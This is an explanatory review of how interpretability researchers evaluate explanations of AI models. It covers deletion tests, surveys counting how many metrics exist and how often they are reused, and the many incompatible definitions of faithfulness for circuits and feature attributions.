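# Why Interpretability Research Keeps Inventing Metrics and Rarely Reuses Them

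## What is an interpretability metric, and what counts as reusing one?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell why a model gave a particular answer just by reading those numbers. Part of the field is called explainable AI, or XAI. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found no consensus on how the two terms differ and treated them as one. They define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms a human can understand.

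Explanations can be wrong, so researchers need ways to score them, and they have produced many. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, complain that these metrics are "inconsistently defined, incompletely reported, and rarely validated against common baselines". How much researchers reuse one another's metrics depends partly on what counts as a metric, and partly on how much of it a later paper must adopt to count as reusing it.

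### What the research produces

The most common type of explanation in Nauta and colleagues' survey is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance for the output. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a photograph of several sheep in which a standard image classifier had detected a cow. They hid random parts of the photograph thousands of times, recorded the classifier's confidence in "cow" each time, and averaged the masks, weighted by that confidence. The resulting map had its highest scores over the one black sheep. The classifier had recognised the white sheep but mistaken the black one for a cow, possibly because its training data held few black sheep.

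Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a model through its internal components and their causal roles. A circuit is a subset of these components that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between word positions. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. They tested this explanation with ablation, which means removing or replacing a component to see what changes. They replaced the output of each attention head outside the 26 with its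 average over similar sentences about unrelated people, and measured how well the model still did the task. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that converts the long list of numbers representing a model's internal activity into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the original from it. The entries of the longer list are called latents. Only a few latents can be active at once, so training pushes each towards a single recurring pattern. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the hope that each latent responds to one concept a human can name. The best-known latent appears in Anthropic's announcement *Golden Gate Claude*. It becomes active when the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet processes a mention or picture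 of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened this latent, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

### Properties, metrics and convincing explanations

A property is a quality that an explanation should have, and a metric is a procedure that turns the property into a number. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats simplicity as a desirable property of heatmaps, which are attributions drawn as images. One of its metrics for simplicity is the size of the heatmap's compressed image file. On one collection of photographs, heatmaps from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) averaged 154 kilobytes, and heatmaps from a gradient-based method averaged 183. The paper also measures simplicity by computing each heatmap's entropy, a statistical measure of disorder, so it has two metrics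 for the same property.

Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties, including compactness and correctness. The most important for what follows is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Faithfulness also has many metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight of them and proves, for three widely used formulas, that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

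Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that this confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons the model never used and has no cause to suspect it.

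Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because human judgement measures plausibility. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Testing whether the explanations help people would therefore not reveal that they are false.

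Real measurements also show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. On film reviews, the paper compared two ways of scoring words: attention weights, which the model itself computes, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single input. Attention was more plausible, agreeing better with the human markings (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect). But it was less faithful, as measured by deleting each method's highest-ranked words, which lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.13 for attention and 0.19 for LIME.

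Mechanistic work runs the same risk, since researchers often name a latent after the examples that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active most of the time on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. If that is right, the label is convincing but describes only the latent's strongest activations.

### Three levels of evaluation

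Metrics also differ in how close they come to real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a three-level scheme that the field still cites. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the people who need them, doing their actual job. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of radiologists trying out software that marks fractures in X-rays. Human-grounded evaluation also uses human subjects but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no people. It computes a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that a shallower tree is easier to follow.

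Proxies are cheap and fast, but Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that they fit best once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people can use. This seems to conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement. The two positions are compatible if the experiments establish that an explanation is useful and the automatic test checks that it is true to the model, but then success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Real models also seldom come with a known correct explanation to check against.

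### A deletion curve, step by step

The deletion test is a functionally grounded metric for faithfulness. If an attribution has found the words a model relies on, deleting those words should quickly lower the model's confidence.

In an invented example, a model reads the review "Wonderful and deeply moving film" and is 95% confident that it is positive. Two attribution methods rank the words. Attribution A gives the order *wonderful*, *film*, *and*, *deeply*, *moving*. Attribution B gives *moving*, *wonderful*, *deeply*, *film*, *and*. A tester deletes the words one at a time in each order and records the model's confidence after every deletion.

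| Words deleted | Text left under A | Confidence | Text left under B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wonderful and deeply moving film | 0.95 | Wonderful and deeply moving film | 0.95 |
| 1 | and deeply moving film | 0.80 | Wonderful and deeply film | 0.90 |
| 2 | and deeply moving | 0.80 | and deeply film | 0.55 |
| 3 | deeply moving | 0.75 | and film | 0.50 |
| 4 | moving | 0.75 | and | 0.50 |
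| 5 | (nothing) | 0.50 | (nothing) | 0.50 |

Plotting confidence against the fraction of words deleted gives the deletion curve, and the score is the area under it. Each deletion moves the curve one fifth of the way along the horizontal axis. Joining the points with straight lines, the area is one fifth of the sum of all the confidences, with the first and last counted at half weight:

A: 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.765

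B: 0.2 × (0.475 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25) = 0.635

A lower area means a faster fall, so B gets the better score. The verdict makes sense here, since the model leans on both "wonderful" and "moving", and A puts "moving" last. (The test has faults of its own: a text with holes in it can confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the explanation.)

### Four degrees of reuse

Suppose a second team publishes a paper that also deletes top-ranked words and measures the model's confidence. The least it can share with the first paper is *the same idea*. Samek and colleagues, Petsiuk and colleagues, and DeYoung and colleagues all share this idea but apply it differently. Samek and colleagues overwrote small square regions of an image with random values, stopped after 100 regions (about 16% of the image) and averaged the drops in the classifier's score, so higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues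 set pixels to zero until none remained and took the area under the curve of the classifier's score, so lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words in a text and averaged the drops.

When words are removed from the film review until none remain, Samek and colleagues' average is 0.19 for A and 0.30 for B. B must score better again because both curves start from the full review and end at the empty one, so the two formulas can differ only in how they scale the points in between. But the 0.30 from one paper and the 0.635 from the other are not comparable, and a reader who missed that higher scores are better only in Samek and colleagues' version would draw the wrong conclusion.

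*The same formula* is a stricter standard. The second team must compute the same quantity that the first team defined, and papers that set out to reuse a metric can fail to meet it. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adopts the deletion metric from RISE by name. RISE plots a class probability, but an object detector outputs boxes as well as class labels, so the paper plots a similarity score between the original detection and the new output. *TimeREISE* (2022) applies the test to time series and computes the area under the curve from classification accuracy. Both adaptations are sensible, but each keeps the metric's name while computing a different quantity from RISE.

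Two programs can implement the same formula and still give different scores, so *the same code* counts as a separate degree of reuse. For example, "area under the curve" does not specify how to compute the area. Joining the points with lines gave 0.635 for B above, but taking the plain average of the six confidences gives 0.65. Programs may also differ in how they break ties between equally ranked words or how many words they delete per step. Running the original code removes these differences, and the code for the RISE metric is public.

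The strictest degree of reuse is *the same code with the same data and settings*. Settings are the choices a metric leaves to its user, and they can determine the result. For example, Samek and colleagues' formula does not specify how many deletions to make. If the second team runs the same program on the film review but stops after one word, A scores 0.075 and B scores 0.025, so the winner changes.

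Such reversals happen with real data too. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits with a faithfulness metric on which lower is better. They changed only what filled the removed pixels. With random noise, LRP came last at 25.19 and a gradient method called Saliency came first at 20.23. With blurring, LRP came first at 19.31 and Saliency scored 22.96. Both fills are in common use. Samek and colleagues chose random values because they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

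Some papers reuse a metric at or near the strictest degree, which lets them put old and new results in one table. Besides their own deletion metric, Petsiuk and colleagues used an older test called the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. They used the same trained networks as an earlier paper, so they could copy its published scores next to their own. On one dataset, RISE scored 87.3%, against 80.0% for the best earlier method.

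Between 2015 and 2022, the deletion idea turned up in work on image classifiers, texts, object detectors and time series. It is one well-used metric if we count by idea, but several if we count by code, data and settings, and nobody can compare their scores across papers. The claim that interpretability researchers rarely reuse metrics can therefore be false at one degree of reuse and true at another, so a count of reuse means little unless we know which degree it covers.

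## How many metrics have been proposed, and how often are they used again?

The largest count comes from *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which found more than 400 metrics in 362 publications. It covers the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI) and includes only metrics that a computer can calculate without human subjects. Many of these metrics differ only in a setting, a dataset or some other detail, so the paper merges them into 41 groups. Metrics in a group share an idea, in the sense of the four degrees of reuse above, but often not a formula. Interpretability therefore has about 40 automatic metrics or more than 400, depending on how much two metrics must share to count as one.

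### A count of inventions

Metrics are hard to search for because authors usually introduce them inside papers about new explanation methods and have no common vocabulary for them. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore searched three databases in January 2025 for reviews of XAI evaluation, then followed the references back to the papers where the metrics first appeared. They read 866 papers in full and kept 362. Of those, 317 came from following references, 39 from a manual search, and only 6 directly from the database search.

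The review excluded papers that evaluated explanations only with existing metrics. It also did not search for later papers citing the ones it included, because this would have made the review unmanageably large. That reason suggests there are many such papers, but the review gives no count.

The references in each group are papers that proposed some version of the metric, so group size doesn't measure reuse. A metric that a hundred teams copied exactly would still have one reference. Groups have 13.4 references on average and a median of 5. Eight groups have only one, but other papers may still have used those metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues warn against treating a low number as a lack of relevance.

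The large groups are more informative. One, with 75 references, contains the deletion test and its relatives. Under the exclusion rule, each of those 75 papers must have introduced its own version, but the paper's introduction refers more loosely to publications that "introduce or utilize" metrics, so a few may have changed nothing. Dozens of teams adopted or reinvented the idea, and nearly all of them changed something.

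Metric invention is also concentrated in a few groups. The three largest hold 245 of the 548 references, or 45%, counting a paper once for each group it belongs to.

### Why surveys report different totals

Dembinsky and colleagues also tabulated 30 earlier reviews. Those that listed individual metrics reported between 6 and 86. The counts vary partly because some reviews covered one type of explanation and others the whole field, and partly because some counts were made after merging metrics. Nauta and colleagues grouped what they found into 29 evaluation methods before counting (Dembinsky and colleagues count 28).

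One of the two reviews that reached 86 is *Evaluating the necessity of the multiple metrics for assessing explainable AI* (2024), in which Pawlicki, Pawlicka and colleagues reviewed metrics with cybersecurity in mind and then tried a selection of them on several explanation methods. They concluded that the growing number of metrics helps people understand AI systems but also brings duplication, ineffective metrics and confusion.

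Inconsistent naming makes metrics and their reuse harder to count. Gipiškis and Kurasova compared eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and credit Pawlicki and colleagues with the fullest account of this problem. Several papers use the same metric name for different calculations, while others use different names for the same property. Anyone who counts by name will therefore mistake different calculations for reuse and miss metrics that were reused under another name.

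Gipiškis and Kurasova found other habits that recur across the eleven surveys. Authors introduce metrics without stating which property they measure, and report scores without the context in which they are valid. Few test how sensitive or stable their metric is, and they rarely acknowledge when two metrics disagree. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a documentation card to address these problems. Their review shows that many survey authors have noticed the same problems, but it does not measure how common each one is.

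### Which ideas recur

Many interpretability papers don't measure anything, so they can't reuse a metric. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 33% gave only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked right. Another group, 58%, evaluated their explanations quantitatively, and 22% ran a user study, with some papers doing both. The quantitative share rose slightly over the period.

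*XAI Evaluation Metrics* (2023) found 6,122 articles on explainable AI, of which about 884 (14%) included metrics for the explanations. This share is lower than the 58% but does not contradict it, because it comes from a first screening of a much broader literature.

Nauta and colleagues also listed the papers that applied each of their 29 methods, drawing on 361 papers. Unlike the VXAI review, their list includes papers that used someone else's metric. The table compares some of its totals with those of the closest VXAI groups.

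| What the test does | Papers applying it (Nauta and colleagues) | Papers proposing a version (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the explanation with an expected answer | 62 | 119 |
| Measures the size of the explanation | 39 | 51 |
| Removes parts of the input in order of importance | 31 | 75 |
| Checks whether a simpler stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original | 24 | 34 |
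| Checks that similar inputs get similar explanations | 19 | 19 |
| Randomises the model and checks that the explanation changes | 5 | 5 |

The rows do not match perfectly. For instance, the count of 119 includes tests on artificial data with a built-in answer, which Nauta and colleagues list separately with 18 papers. The two reviews probably share some papers too. Even so, the same three ideas are the most common in both lists, which is decent evidence that researchers return to a small set of ideas.

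Still, none of these methods is close to standard. The most common one appears in 62 of 361 papers (17%). It often measures plausibility, because the expected answer comes from people's knowledge of the subject. Eight of the 29 methods appear in only two papers each.

The list also cannot show whether two papers in the same row used the same formula. The third row, for example, is the deletion test, which papers vary in the ways described earlier and in other ways. Some report how steeply the curve falls, or how many parts they had to remove before the model's decision changed.

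Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They used a language model to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 interpretability papers claims. The papers came from recent editions of three major machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). About 77% claimed a new explanation method as their main contribution, and 17%, or roughly a hundred papers in about two years, claimed a new evaluation metric. The share claiming a new metric varied from 13% at ICML 2023 to 24% at ICLR 2025, without a steady trend in between.

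The same data provide the best available evidence that reuse is common. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness. Even if these included every paper that claimed a new metric, 39% of all papers claimed to test faithfulness without claiming a new metric. Most of these presumably took their test from earlier work, though some may have devised their own without saying it was new.

These percentages are approximate. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand, each to one question about one paper, and agreed with 88% of them. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

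They also found that 74% of papers compare their work with existing interpretability methods. But a team can make that comparison by scoring its own method and older ones on a metric it has just invented. Those scores can be compared within the paper, but nobody can add them to a table from another paper.

### Tests with people

Few papers on explainable AI report testing explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search a large database of scientific literature. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and read the 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned some kind of test with people. Of those 253, 128 reported evaluating an explanation with human subjects, or 0.7% of the original total.

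That percentage is almost certainly too low. The filter matched words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "study", so it would miss an abstract that says only "we conducted a user study". It would also miss any paper that mentions its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues did not read the roughly 18,000 papers that the filter excluded, but they argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%.

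Reviews that examined the papers' contents found that a larger share tested explanations on people. Nauta and colleagues put the share at 22% and Moshkovitz and colleagues at 11%, both for leading conferences. The difference may not reflect a decline, since one team read the papers and the other relied on a language model. Roughly a tenth to a fifth of papers at such conferences test explanations on people, but the share in the wider literature is unknown.

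Tests with people vary in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many measured little more than whether participants found an explanation explainable. Among the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, only 23% involved domain experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments with people to come before automatic proxies, but most papers that choose a proxy today include no such experiments.

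### Mechanistic interpretability

The counts so far mostly concern explanations of single predictions. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers have criticised how methods are evaluated, but there is much less data on the metrics they use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that the field lacks standardised evaluation and that its methods use incompatible metrics. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that most studies of a model's internal features use measures specific to their technique. Work on sparse autoencoders, for example, often reports how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the model's original activity, which can be a routine measure for that technique but meaningless for others.

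The closest thing to a count of reuse is a table in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) of the metrics in 19 earlier studies. The table covers one narrow task, scoring a short text description of a single unit, such as a neuron or a latent. If the description is "dogs", the score should reflect whether the unit is active on dogs and inactive on everything else. Leaving aside small modifications, the table contains eleven different formulas.

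The most common metric is recall, the share of the unit's most activating inputs that fit the description. Five studies used it, four of them with slight changes. Three studies used intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of cases where both the unit is active and the description fits by the number where at least one is true. A 2017 study introduced the approach of computing IoU pixel by pixel on labelled images, and the two later studies reused it with the same formula.

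Some of the variety is only apparent. Two other studies used the F1 score, which is another way of combining the same quantities. Suppose a unit is active on 10 images, the description fits 10 images, and 5 images are in both sets. IoU is 5 / 15 = 0.33, and F1 is (2 × 5) / (10 + 10) = 0.50. As Oikarinen and colleagues show, one can always be computed from the other:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two metrics always rank descriptions in the same order. A count of formulas would still include both.

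The scores from the two F1 studies are not comparable, even though both studies used the same formula. One judged whole inputs, using generated text and a model's labels, while the other judged individual tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), using an existing labelled dataset.

The automated interpretability score has had a similar history. A language model reads the description of a unit and predicts when the unit will be active, and the score measures how well the predictions match the unit's actual activity. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes this approach as widely adopted, but four studies in the table by Oikarinen and colleagues share only the basic idea. The 2023 study by Bills and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which compares the predicted and actual values. Two later studies of latents used Spearman correlation, which compares only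 their order. A fourth study returned to Pearson but applied it to image models and dropped the original way of sampling inputs.

This table is too small to show how often the field reuses metrics. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to include every metric from earlier work, so they had a reason to include unusual ones. Their table also doesn't cover circuits. There seems to be no larger count for mechanistic interpretability. Citation counts would be a poor substitute because papers cite metrics they never use.

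### Code and settings

There is very little evidence about reuse beyond the level of the formula. Dembinsky and colleagues list a 2023 survey by Le and colleagues that found 86 metrics in 17 public software toolkits. Since more than 400 metrics have been proposed, this suggests that most never reach a shared toolkit, although the two surveys have different dates and may differ in what they count as separate metrics. Gipiškis and Kurasova report that one of their eleven surveys found many metrics with no code. A team that wants to use one of these has to write its own program, which introduces small differences.

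Some papers do use the shared evaluations that are available. For example, *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) both score their autoencoders with metrics from SAEBench. But none of the reviews records how many papers ran an existing program instead of writing a new one, or how many kept its data and settings. Outside published evaluations, metrics of any kind may be uncommon. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 35% had used a clear quantitative metric to check their explanations, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

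The claim that researchers rarely reuse metrics is therefore wrong about the ideas behind the metrics, at least for a few popular families such as deletion tests and comparisons with an expected answer. It seems closer to the truth for exact formulas, since so many papers in those families introduced their own variant, but the reviews that show this left out papers that used an existing formula unchanged. Nobody knows how often researchers reuse code, either alone or with the same data and settings. To find out, someone would have to choose some named metrics, follow the papers that cite them, and record what each paper actually ran. Researchers have made this kind of count for machine translation.

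## Do two papers that report "faithfulness" measure the same thing?

Two papers that report "faithfulness" usually don't measure the same thing, or at least not closely enough for a reader to compare their scores. The word covers many calculations, both for circuits and for feature attributions, even though so many papers claim to test faithfulness that it ought to be a good candidate for a shared standard. The choice of calculation can decide which explanation looks best.

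### The formula for circuits

Many circuit papers compute faithfulness as a ratio. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a competition between circuit-finding methods, give it as:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, C is the circuit, and m measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. In the task about Mary and John, m can be the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" as the next word minus its raw score for "John". The term m(N) is this difference when the whole network runs normally. Researchers get m(C) by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring the difference again, and m(∅), the score of the "empty circuit", by ablating everything.

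The denominator is therefore how much of the behaviour there was to lose, and the numerator is how much of it the circuit keeps. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. Scores above 1 are possible, because some of the components left out may have been working against the right answer. (The MIB benchmark, which the competition used, derives its two scores from this ratio at several circuit sizes.)

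The formula doesn't specify what replaces an ablated component's output. In an invented example, the full model scores 4.0. One team replaces each output with its average over many sentences, and measures 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.2 for the circuit. Another team uses the outputs from a sentence with a different answer, which push the model towards the wrong name, so the empty circuit scores −1.0 and the circuit scores 1.5.

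First team: f = (3.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.77

Second team: f = (1.5 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.50

The model, the circuit and the formula are the same in both cases, but the formula can vary too. When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the Mary-and-John task, they divided its logit difference by the full model's without subtracting the empty circuit's score. On the invented numbers, this formula gives 80% for the first team and 37.5% for the second.

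### Six choices in an ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) breaks an ablation down into six choices. The table shows the choices made in two earlier circuit evaluations, one by Wang and colleagues and the other in a 2023 study by Conmy and colleagues on finding circuits automatically. MLP blocks are the parts of a language model that process each word position separately.

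| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or latents | Attention heads | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Component | A part's whole output (node), what it sends to one other part (edge), or a full route from input to output (branch) | Node | Edge |
| Replacement value | Zeros, random noise, an average, or the value from another input | Average | Another input |
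| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specific | All |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered input | Damage | Damage |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

The last two choices determine what a good result looks like. If researchers damage everything outside a good circuit, the model should still do the task, which suggests that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. Damaging the circuit itself should make the model fail, which supports the different claim that the circuit is necessary.

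Miller and colleagues compared seven studies published between 2020 and 2023 and found that no two made the same six choices. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. With edges and specific token positions, which is how Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit, the median was well over 100%. Replacing activations with values from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position instead of specific ones also lowered the scores. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

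Details outside the six choices also mattered. Scores rose with the number of sentences averaged, and they were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The order of averaging and dividing mattered too. Suppose the full model scores 1 and 5 on two sentences and the circuit scores 2 and 3. Dividing the averages gives 2.5 / 3 = 83%, but averaging the two ratios (200% and 60%) gives 130%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

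An average can also hide large differences between sentences. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not on many of the sentences.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One was meant to help a model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything outside it with values from a prompt about another athlete, it was right 0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement values carried a wrong answer. Averages gave a dramatically different result. (The original researchers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this doesn't refute them.)

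Unlike these experiments, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) varied granularity, across six tasks and five models. It tested whether removing a task's own circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the extra loss of accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points with one of the paper's two circuit-finding methods. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but less consistent across examples of the same task. With the same method, the median share of a single example's circuit that was common to the task's examples was 3.9% for neurons and 88.6% for the larger components. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model has task-specific circuits, depending on whether the circuits are made of neurons or larger components.

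### Recent circuit papers

Papers published since then still differ in the replacement values they use and in whether they average before or after taking the ratio. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces neuron activations with their averages and divides one average score by another. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses values from another prompt and averages the ratios.

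*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also reports the ratio, but uses different ablations for the baseline and the circuit. It ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons to compute the baseline, but only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards to test a circuit. A circuit with no neurons in it could therefore score above 0, because the attention heads and early layers would still be working. This may suit a study of late neurons, but the score is not comparable with one from a paper that ablates everything outside the circuit.

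Other papers use "faithfulness" for different quantities. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. A score of 0 means a perfect match under this definition but a worthless circuit under the ratio. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) defines faithfulness as how much of the model's accuracy remains when only the selected attention heads are active.

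Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that even the choice between logits and probabilities can change which components look most important. The variation matters more when researchers use a score to decide whether a circuit is faithful. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), following earlier work, calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the performance difference between the normal and altered inputs. A circuit could pass that threshold with one ablation method and fail it with another.

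### Faithfulness of feature attributions

Attribution metrics are based on different assumptions about what an explanation means. Shanklin and colleagues sort their eight criteria into three groups. The first group checks whether attribution scores predict how much the model's output changes when parts of the input change. The second removes the parts marked as important and checks whether the output changes. The third keeps those parts, removes or alters the rest, and checks whether the output stays about the same.

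An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a film review contains "wonderful" and "moving", and either word alone makes the model 95% confident that the review is positive. An explanation names only "wonderful". If you keep that word and delete the rest, the confidence stays at 95%, so the explanation does well on what DeYoung and colleagues call sufficiency. If you delete only that word, the confidence also stays at 95%, because "moving" remains, so the explanation does badly on what they call comprehensiveness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a similar split between metrics that detect false positives (parts wrongly marked as important) and metrics that detect false negatives (important parts left unmarked).

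Several studies have applied different metrics to the same explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested four attribution methods on 10,000 small photographs, along with an edge detector that ignores the model. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, SHAP or gradient⊙input came top, depending on what replaced the pixels. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, which should barely affect the model if the explanation is good, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient⊙input came last.

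Tomsett and colleagues also compared the first deletion test with a metric that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the effect with the pixel's attribution score. Across photographs, the correlation between the two metrics was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Even a single metric often ranked the methods differently from one photograph to the next. The consistency of these rankings, scored from 0 (random) to 1 (identical), was at most 0.48, and researchers often treat scores below 0.65 as unreliable. These results come from one model and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such inconsistency can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is.

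In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give the example of a model that classified "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. Of four methods used to explain the classification, LIME came first on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the model's classification changes, but last on sufficiency. A method that scores each word by the effect of leaving it out came last on the first metric and first on sufficiency.

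To choose between six such metrics, Chan and colleagues checked how often each gave a better score to a real method's explanation than to random word scores. With the language model BERT, comprehensiveness did so 77% of the time and sufficiency 74%. A metric that deletes only the top word did so 8% of the time, mainly because one deletion rarely changes the model's decision, so most comparisons end in a tie. This is a reason to avoid that metric, but it doesn't settle a disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, since both usually score real explanations better than random ones.

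Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, show a gradient method that ranked first of three on one faithfulness metric and last on another. They also tested whether each metric's ranking of methods stays the same after small disturbances to the input or the model. On a scale where 1 is ideal, Faithfulness Correlation scored about 0.34 and Pixel-Flipping, a deletion test, scored about 0.71. Some of the disagreement between metrics may therefore be noise.

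*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison, scored 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It tested whether the ranks each method received from different metrics were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, the metrics agreed significantly better than chance in a large majority of cases for three methods, including Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including DeepLIFT. These figures also include metrics for robustness and complexity, and a failed test isn't proof of disagreement, because it compares only a handful of ranks. Still, a paper that tests one of those four methods with one or two metrics could easily get a flattering result by luck or by choosing favorable metrics.

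Some metrics do agree. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found that five faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency and Samek and colleagues' deletion metric, produced strongly correlated rankings. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces another score and compares it with infidelity and Faithfulness Correlation. When all three were used to rank four explanation methods on the same data and model, the new score's average correlations with the two older metrics were 0.43 and 0.45.

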